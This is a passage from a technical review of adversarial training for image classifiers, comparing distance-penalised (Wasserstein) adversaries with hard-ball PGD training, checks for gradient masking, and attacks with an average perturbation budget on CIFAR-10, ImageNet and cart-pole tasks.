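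Wasted transport can explain little of the difference between the methods. The paper estimates the Monge gap for plain ascent at 0.0008 and describes this as an upper bound on the true gap. Multiplying it by γ gives a shortfall of at most 0.024 in the average surrogate. WFR had a gap seven times as large, yet it was more robust than plain ascent.

The baselines also look weak. In 2018, Rony's team reported 67.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of the same size, which is 17 points above the hard ball here and 10 points above the convex-network map. The networks differ, and AutoAttack might lower the 2018 figure, but the gaps are large.

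One possible cause is the step rule for the hard ball. The rule sets the step size from the curvature of the objective and falls back to 0.0002 wherever the objective does not curve downwards. For a locally linear network, cross-entropy never curves downwards and the ball adds no curvature, so the step size would always be 0.0002. Twenty steps of that size would reach the edge of the ball only if the gradient had an average length of at least 125. Abdollahpoorrostam's team say they searched over fixed and adaptive step sizes for every method and kept the best, so a poor step rule may not be the whole explanation.

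Several other details limit what the table can show:

- The paper does not give the average distance that pictures moved at γ = 30, so the penalty and the hard ball may not be equally strong.

- It does not give the surrogate value that each adversary reached, which would be the direct test of whether the new adversaries are stronger.

- The accuracies have no error bars, and the variation between training runs is unknown.

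- The main text treats the runtimes as total training times, while the appendix calls them times per pass through the data. The ratios between methods are the same either way.

- The appendix gives 512 rows in A for the convex-network map in one place and 128 in another. With 128 rows, accuracy under PGD was 55.2%, about the same as MPA's.

### Tests in one and two dimensions

Sharing destinations is much more plausible when a batch can cover the space. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart while the adversary changed only the pole's mass and length, two dimensions that a batch of 64 examples covers well. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, for which each controller kept the pole up at γ = 1.

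| Training method | Original conditions | Heavy pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 186 | 179 | 158 |
| Plain penalised ascent | 342 | 279 | 238 |
| Hard limit | 345 | 286 | 244 |
| MPA | 570 | 426 | 340 |
| Convex-network map | 829 | 725 | 473 |

The differences are far larger than on photographs, and the two new methods also came first and second at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. But with ordinary training, the pole stayed up for only 186 steps even under the training conditions. Part of the gain may therefore come from better learning in general, as well as from protection against changed conditions.

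A regression test with a single uncertain number shows more clearly why reassignment helps. Plain ascent cannot make points cross on a line, so reassignment cannot reduce transport in this test. MPA still did better with the same number of search steps, because reassignment gave the search better starting points, as in the example with two hills.

### Masked gradients

A network can appear robust because its gradients are missing, random, or too small for the attack to use. The attack then fails to find harmful perturbations that exist close to the picture. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on this effect.

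Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that their convex-network map does not, because accuracy fell by only 0.4 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 3.55 points for plain ascent. They say this agreement "certifies" real robustness. Their other evidence is a set of plots in which the loss rises smoothly around two test images.

A large gap between the two attacks is a warning sign, but a small one can also mean that both attacks failed. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so masking can weaken them along with PGD. The fourth uses random search, which offers some protection but can also fail. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes two defences, CAAA and SODEF, against which gradient-free attacks did more damage than AutoAttack.

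The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy also depends on how strong the PGD attack is. The ordinarily trained network, which has no defence, had an accuracy of 14.76% under PGD and 0.20% under AutoAttack. This gap of 14.56 points suggests that the PGD attack was weak. Plain ascent's gap of 3.55 points is not evidence of masking either, since Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost 3 points in Croce and Hein's tests.

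Athalye's team list five signs of masking, and *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows how to check for all of them. Without masking, attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks, and attacks that use the network's gradients should beat those that do not. A larger radius should lower accuracy, and an unlimited radius should lower it to zero. Random sampling should not find harmful perturbations that PGD missed. In that paper's check, sampling 100,000 random points around each picture that had survived PGD revealed none.

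The test with an unlimited radius is especially informative because an attacker who can change a picture completely should always succeed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that the Adversarial Interpolation defence kept some accuracy even in this test, so the attack itself must have failed. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) varied the number of attack steps up to 1,000 and found that accuracy stopped falling after about 50.

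For the convex-network map, the published checks include only the overall AutoAttack result and the two loss plots. They do not include a one-step attack, larger or unlimited radii, or random sampling, and they do not report AutoAttack's random search separately. Gradient masking is still not the most likely explanation for the 57.71%, because its most common causes are absent. The convex network is used only in training, and the finished classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 without random or non-differentiable parts. Its gradients could still be very small, but running PGD with a growing radius would take little compute and could detect this.

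## Measured robustness and accuracy of the two versions

An attack limited to a ball favours the network trained with that limit, and an attack with an average budget favours the one trained with a penalty. A stronger training adversary usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so a network trained with a penalty that keeps perturbations small will look more accurate but less robust than one trained with a large ball, regardless of which version is better.

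A fair comparison matches either the mean distance that the two adversaries move the examples or the clean accuracy of the two networks. Matching clean accuracy takes several training runs to adjust the adversaries, but it works even when the two versions measure distance in different norms. It also ensures that both networks lose the same amount of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. The test should then include attacks that were not used to train either network.

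In two comparisons from earlier sections, the two versions had nearly equal clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD training beat WRM at γ = 1 by about ten points under AutoAttack in experiments by Bui's team, and training with a hard limit beat plain penalised ascent by 1.4 points in the 2026 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam's team. Both teams attacked the networks within the ball used for the hard-limited training, which gave the hard limit an advantage.

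### Early tests on digits and a balanced pole

Sinha and colleagues matched the mean distance by the rule described earlier. They trained a small convolutional network with ELU units on MNIST in five ways: on clean digits, with a one-step attack, with an iterated version of that attack, with PGD, and with WRM. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly.

The main test was a 15-step PGD attack with a hard limit in the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. WRM made the fewest errors in both norms, even though this test should, if anything, have favoured the network trained with PGD. The results were similar under one-step and iterated attacks. When Sinha's team halved γ and enlarged the other methods' radius to match, the differences between the methods shrank. Lowering γ further also brought smaller and smaller gains against an adversary of fixed strength.

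A second comparison tested WRM against models trained with an ℓ∞ limit. At small budgets, WRM performed about as well as they did. At larger budgets, it did better on clean digits and against imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. The matching rule probably contributed to this pattern, because it allowed the other models' adversary a much larger ℓ2 distance than WRM's adversary used. Training on much larger perturbations should reduce clean accuracy somewhat and improve robustness to large attacks, whether the adversary has a limit or a penalty.

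Sinha and colleagues judged that WRM's mistakes on heavily perturbed digits looked the most reasonable to a human. WRM classified a handwritten 8 as a 3, while the iterated method classified it as a 2 and PGD as a 0. But the networks trained on clean digits and on one-step perturbations also classified it as a 3, so this digit is weak evidence for that judgment. All these results predate AutoAttack, and testing with a 15-step attack on MNIST can considerably overstate robustness.

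In the same paper's cart-pole experiment, a program learned to keep a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. It learned a table of the long-run reward for each push, with 30 values for the pole's angle and 15 for its angular speed. After each push, the adversary replaced the next state with one that minimised the immediate reward plus γ times the cost of the shift. No fixed radius matched the chosen γ, because the size of the shifts changed as the program learned, so Sinha's team compared the program only with an ordinarily trained one. The results table gives the average number of steps, out of 400, for which each program kept the pole up.

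| Environment | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

With a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both programs reached the full 400 steps. The gains in the harder environments are large, considering that the adversary had shifted states but not changed the pole or gravity. The penalised program also learned faster in the original environment, and Sinha's team suggest that the shifts may have made it explore more.

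The experiment is stronger evidence for training with an adversary than for using a penalty. In the later cart-pole test by Abdollahpoorrostam's team, a hard limit did about as well as the plain penalty.

### A five-step attack with one multiplier

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, matched clean accuracy instead and tested mainly with attacks that no network had met in training. They were looking for a remedy to a known weakness of adversarial training, which protects well against the attack used in training and often poorly against others. Their adversary maximises

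loss(θ; x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂,

where λ is the penalty weight. The distance is not squared, so a loss that levels off and a search of only five steps have to keep the perturbation finite.

1. Start with a perturbation δ of random normal noise.

2. At step i, for i from 0 to 4, compute the gradient of the loss minus λᵢ‖δ‖₂, with λᵢ = λ × 0.1^(1 − i/5).

3. Divide this gradient by the size of its largest entry, and add αᵢ times the result to δ, with αᵢ = α × 0.1^(i/5).

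The multiplier rises from 0.10λ to 0.63λ over the five steps, while the step size falls from α to 0.16α. Early steps mainly increase the loss, with little penalty on distance, and later ones move the picture back towards the original where this reduces the loss only slightly. The multiplier is "fixed" in the sense that every picture has the same schedule.

The step sizes also act as a hard limit. Dividing by the largest entry keeps any pixel value from moving by more than αᵢ at step i. The five step sizes add up to 2.44α, so every value ends within 2.44α of its noisy starting point, whatever λ is. The method therefore combines the two versions, with the penalty mainly determining how far each picture moves within that limit.

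Each step takes about as long as a PGD step. The search uses five steps instead of the usual ten, so it takes about half as long as in ordinary PGD training.

### Results against unseen attacks

Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this attack and with more than ten other methods. They adjusted the size of the training perturbations to bring clean accuracy close to 80%, using a radius of 10/255 for hard ℓ∞ training and 1.3 for hard ℓ2 training. These two came close to the target, but some other methods missed it by several percentage points.

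Three of the tests used attacks that some methods had trained on: PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1, and an attack limited by the feature-based distance LPIPS. The other seven attacks, which count as unseen, shift the colours, move pixels sideways, warp the picture, perturb its JPEG encoding, add random noise, blur it, or change only ten pixels. The table also includes PAT, an earlier training method that penalises the LPIPS distance.

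| Test | Hard ℓ∞ | Hard ℓ2 | LPIPS penalty (PAT) | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 79.98% | 78.59% | 80.31% | 80.43% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit | 53.41% | 45.60% | 43.19% | 48.12% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit | 38.45% | 51.48% | 46.19% | 54.17% |
| Colour shift | 58.94% | 53.57% | 66.45% | 69.14% |
| Pixels moved sideways | 16.17% | 19.73% | 45.31% | 41.57% |
| Elastic warp | 34.28% | 26.67% | 34.02% | 36.83% |
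| JPEG encoding | 38.57% | 60.14% | 48.16% | 61.37% |
| Random noise | 36.61% | 52.30% | 39.06% | 52.93% |
| Blur | 54.08% | 58.35% | 55.89% | 62.36% |
| Ten pixels | 47.25% | 63.30% | 57.22% | 63.37% |
| Mean of the seven unseen | 40.84% | 47.72% | 49.44% | 55.37% |

Hard ℓ∞ training led by more than five points against the ℓ∞ attack. The penalised network did better than both hard-limited networks in all the other tests, including the ℓ2 attack that one of them was trained against. It beat hard ℓ2 training by an average of 7.65 points on the unseen attacks.

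Nearly 90% of that gain over the ℓ2 ball comes from three of the seven attacks, those that shift colours, move pixels sideways or warp the picture. On JPEG encoding, random noise and the ten-pixel attack, the two ℓ2 methods differ by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The attack limited by LPIPS defeated all four networks, leaving the penalised one with 1.50% accuracy and PAT, the best of them, with 5.14%.

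Results were similar for a ResNet-34 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All four networks had a clean accuracy of about 70%. Over eight unseen attacks, the penalised network averaged 40.51% accuracy, compared with 37.35% for PAT, 34.22% for hard ℓ∞ training and 33.44% for hard ℓ2 training. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, hard ℓ∞ training was again more accurate than the penalised network, at 50.35% compared with 46.47%.

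Azizmalayeri and Rohban's tables contain no AutoAttack figures, and their PGD attack used 40 steps. They also found a stronger variant that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries instead of only their signs. At 8/255, it lowered the accuracy of the hard ℓ2 network from 45.60% to 43.05% and that of the hard ℓ∞ network from 53.41% to 52.06%. They report this variant only for networks trained with a hard limit, so its effect on the penalised network is unknown. Most of the unseen attacks also depend on gradients, and a network with very small gradients could do well against them without being robust.

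### Testing the explanation

Azizmalayeri and Rohban explain their gains with the envelope theorem. For an unsquared penalty, the theorem implies that, at the radius matching λ, the worst loss within an ℓ2 ball rises by λ per unit of radius. If a new attack produces a perturbation whose length differs by Δε from the one used in training, the resulting loss is therefore at most about λΔε above the worst loss at the training length. A small λ would thus protect the network against attacks that differ slightly from the training attack.

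They measured this rate, which they called the effective λ, on trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that their own had the lowest value. The DDN, MMA and IAAT methods adapt the training distance to each picture.

| Training method | Effective λ | Mean accuracy, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.38 | 55.37% |
| Hard ℓ∞ | 0.63 | 40.84% |
| PAT | 0.76 | 49.44% |
| Hard ℓ2 | 0.86 | 47.72% |
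| IAAT | 0.96 | 42.43% |
| DDN | 1.14 | 36.10% |
| MMA | 1.65 | 45.16% |

Hard ℓ∞ training gives the second-lowest λ, the rate at which a margin between scores changes, but also the second-lowest accuracy on unseen attacks. The rank correlation between low λ and high accuracy is 0.5 across the seven networks and only 0.2 without the penalised one. A low λ can also simply mean that the network is less confident, because doubling every score doubles λ without changing any answer.

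The penalised network's accuracy falls faster than that of the hard-limit networks as the attack radius grows, contrary to the argument that a low λ makes a network less sensitive to the exact size of an attack. When the ℓ2 radius rises from 0.75 to 1.25, the penalised network loses 15.9 points and the hard ℓ2 network 14.7. When the ℓ∞ radius rises from 6/255 to 10/255, the penalised network loses 19.0 points, the hard ℓ2 network 16.9 and the hard ℓ∞ network 15.0. The argument also requires Δε to be small, but a shift in colour or a slight warp can move a picture a long way in ℓ2 distance even if a person barely notices it.

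The penalty's lead may also come from giving each picture its own distance. Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested this by adding unequal distances to hard-limited training. They allowed the full radius only when the network gave a picture's correct label a probability above 0.5. For lower probabilities they reduced the radius in stages, down to 3% of the full radius for those below 0.1. The mean accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 40.84% to 44.52% with the ℓ∞ limit, but only from 47.72% to 48.56% with the ℓ2 limit. Unequal distances, at least in this coarse form, account for about a ninth of the penalty's lead over hard ℓ2 training.

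The rest could come from other differences between the methods, such as the loss, the shrinking steps or the starting noise. With the stated default variance of 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 5.5, several times the ℓ2 test radius. Some of this noise may remain after the five steps and have the same effect as ordinary training on noisy pictures. The tables include no hard-ball run with the same loss, noise and step schedule, which would separate these effects from that of the penalty.

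Azizmalayeri and Rohban also trained a network with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using only three CIFAR-10 classes because the attack is slow. This network's accuracy fell faster than that of the others as the ℓ2 radius of the test attack grew from 0.1 to 2. The attack adjusts the penalty weight for each picture to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and a network trained only on such perturbations has little protection against larger ones. Adjusting the weight for each picture therefore helps measure the distance to the decision boundary, but can make the trained network less robust.

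### Why confident answers move the most

In the earlier example with the logistic loss, the penalised adversary moved the wrongly classified point the furthest and the safe one the least. Azizmalayeri and Rohban found the opposite on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Their attack moved a picture further the more confident the network was in the correct label, and hardly moved pictures that the network confidently misclassified. PGD moved all pictures about equally far.

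The difference comes from the use of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which stops rising once the wrong label leads by a chosen amount. Suppose that amount is zero and the classifier is linear, with a weight vector of length 1. For any λ below 1, moving a correctly classified point towards the boundary raises the loss by more than the penalty, but moving it past the boundary doesn't raise the loss any further. A point with margin 2 therefore moves by 2, while points with margins 0 and −1 stay where they are.

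Once a picture is misclassified, the loss is flat, so only the penalty acts and the search pulls the picture back towards the original. Correctly classified pictures have to be moved as far as the decision boundary, which is usually further away when the network is confident. Without this cut-off, the margin loss for a linear classifier would have the same slope everywhere, and misclassified points would move as far as the rest.

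Whether a penalty emphasizes easy or hard examples therefore depends on the loss. The logistic loss makes it concentrate on examples the model already misclassifies, while a margin loss that levels off shifts the emphasis to correctly classified examples that a perturbation could still make wrong, which is closer to what robust accuracy measures.

### Hard-ball networks under an average budget

The tests so far limited the attack on each picture, whereas a penalty corresponds to a limit on the average across pictures. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard under such an average limit in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. The root mean squared distance could be at most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the same numbers as the usual hard limits.

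For small budgets δ, the two worst-case losses have simple approximations:

hard limit:  ordinary loss + δ × mean gradient size

average budget:  ordinary loss + δ × root mean squared gradient size.

Gradient size here is how fast the loss can rise per unit of distance. If it is 1 for one picture and 3 for another, the mean is 2 and the root mean square is 2.24, so the average budget lets the attacker raise the loss about 12% more than the hard limit does. The mean and root mean square are equal only when the gradient size is the same for every picture.

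The attack extends PGD by moving each image in the usual direction, but by an amount proportional to the size of its gradient. A projection then keeps the average perturbation across the dataset within the budget. The choice of loss was critical. The table gives the average accuracy of the leading networks.

| Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
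| Average budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Average budget, DLR loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Average budget, rectified DLR loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

An attacker with an average budget can do anything a hard-limited attacker can, so a perfect average-budget attack would never leave accuracy higher. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, the average-budget attack with cross-entropy left accuracy higher than AutoAttack, which is hard-limited. This may be partly because AutoAttack is a stronger search, but cross-entropy also makes the attacker waste budget on pictures that are already misclassified, as the logistic adversary did in the earlier example. The DLR loss, which divides the gap between the correct label's score and its best rival's by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, also keeps rewarding changes to misclassified pictures. Bai and colleagues rectified it by setting it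 to zero for those pictures. The attacker then saves its budget for pictures it can still flip, and accuracy falls 12 to 14 points below the AutoAttack figures.

### Accuracy by order of the ball

The 2023 attack still underestimated the damage. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for harmful pictures from the division of the budget. For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 picture, its program tries the three wrong labels with the highest scores. It takes up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the radius, to raise the wrong label's score relative to the correct one. When the classifier's answer changes, the program repeatedly halves the last step to locate the decision boundary more exactly, and it keeps the nearest misclassified picture.

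A linear program then computes how much of each picture's probability mass to move. Exact distances matter because the order-2 budget is measured in squared distance. If a search stops at 6/255 when the boundary lies at 3/255, moving that picture uses four times as much of the budget as necessary.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 attack reduced accuracy to 46.71% under the order-2 budget. When Le's team also let that attack search a larger radius, refined its results by halving, and divided the budget optimally, accuracy fell to 31.42%. Their own search lowered it to 25.19%. Most of the improvement came from better use of the budget.

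The next table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack in the comparison. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| ResNet-18 trained for | Clean | Order ∞ (hard limit) | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Larger networks show the same decline. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, a WideResNet-94-16, had 93.68% clean accuracy, which fell to 73.82% under a hard limit, 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1.

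Any network with a finite distance to the boundary, including one trained with a penalty, loses some accuracy when the attacker has a budget of order p instead of a hard limit at the same radius. For example, if a network classifies every picture correctly and every picture lies at twice the radius from the boundary, a hard-limited attacker can't flip any of them. An attacker with the budget can flip a share of (1/2)ᵖ, which is 25% at order 2 and 50% at order 1.

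With the search Le's team used, the CIFAR-10 network trained with a hard ball kept 58.54% accuracy under the hard limit and 25.19% at order 2, so the average budget was enough to flip another 33% of the pictures. If the attacker used the whole budget, those pictures were typically about 1.5 to 1.7 times the radius away, or 12/255 to 14/255. The network's protection therefore ends not far beyond the ball it trained on. An attack that changes some pictures by this much and leaves others alone may be easier to notice, but the average budget doesn't account for visibility.

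Both sets of tests measure how much hard-ball networks lose when the limit applies to the average perturbation. Neither includes WRM, so they don't show whether networks trained with a distance penalty would have lost less.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Penalised training minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, while these tests measure accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case loss and accuracy under attack can rank networks in opposite orders, even if the attack is perfect. For every radius and every order of the ball, including the hard limit, there are a dataset and two classifiers for which the classifier with the lower worst-case cross-entropy is almost always wrong under attack, while the other is always right.

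A small example without perturbations shows how this happens. With two labels, a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, and its loss is 0.673. A second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 95% of the examples and 0.999 on the rest. It is wrong 95% of the time, but its average loss is only 0.660.

Only one kind of loss always ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy. For each label, it must take one value for correct answers and a higher value for wrong ones. These values may vary by label, but the difference between them must be the same for every label. Such a loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the DLR loss don't meet this condition.

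Higher accuracy can also accompany higher loss in practice, though the theorem's extreme case needs artificial classifiers. Le's team compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first network at orders 1, 2 and infinity. Therefore, neither a lower WRM certificate nor a lower worst-case loss inside a hard ball guarantees higher robust accuracy.

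### Training against the average budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to restore some of the lost accuracy by training. Their method sets the perturbation budget directly, because a fixed multiplier, as in WRM, may not match the budget a user wants. It replaces the hard limit on each perturbation in TRADES with a limit on the root mean squared distance.

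An average over all training pictures is hard to work with when the program processes only one batch at a time. Before each batch, the program uses a random tenth of the training set to estimate the root mean squared gradient size for the whole set, and smooths this estimate over time. It then sets the batch's radius in proportion to the batch's own gradient size. With an overall budget of 8/255, a batch whose gradients are 1.5 times the estimated size gets a radius of 12/255. If the network stayed fixed, the batches together would use the intended budget.

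The attack and the learning step also need different losses. The rectified DLR loss works well for the attack because it leaves out pictures the network already misclassifies. But the network couldn't learn from those pictures with that loss, so the program updates the parameters with cross-entropy.

Bai and colleagues used the method to fine-tune five networks from RobustBench that were already robust to hard-limited attacks. They randomised the last layer or added a little noise to all the parameters, then trained for at most 20 passes through the data. Fine-tuning improved accuracy under the average budget and left accuracy under the hard limit about the same. The gains were smaller for networks previously trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although some of these improved even when fine-tuned with only the original CIFAR-10 data.

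These results suggest that hard-ball training produces models that could be more robust to attacks with an average budget, and that a short second stage of fine-tuning can add some of that robustness without giving up robustness to hard-limit attacks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the evaluation used a 20-step version of the 2023 attack. On the ResNet-18 that Le's team examined, even the 50-step version underestimated the damage by more than 20 points, so a stronger attack could reduce or eliminate the gain.
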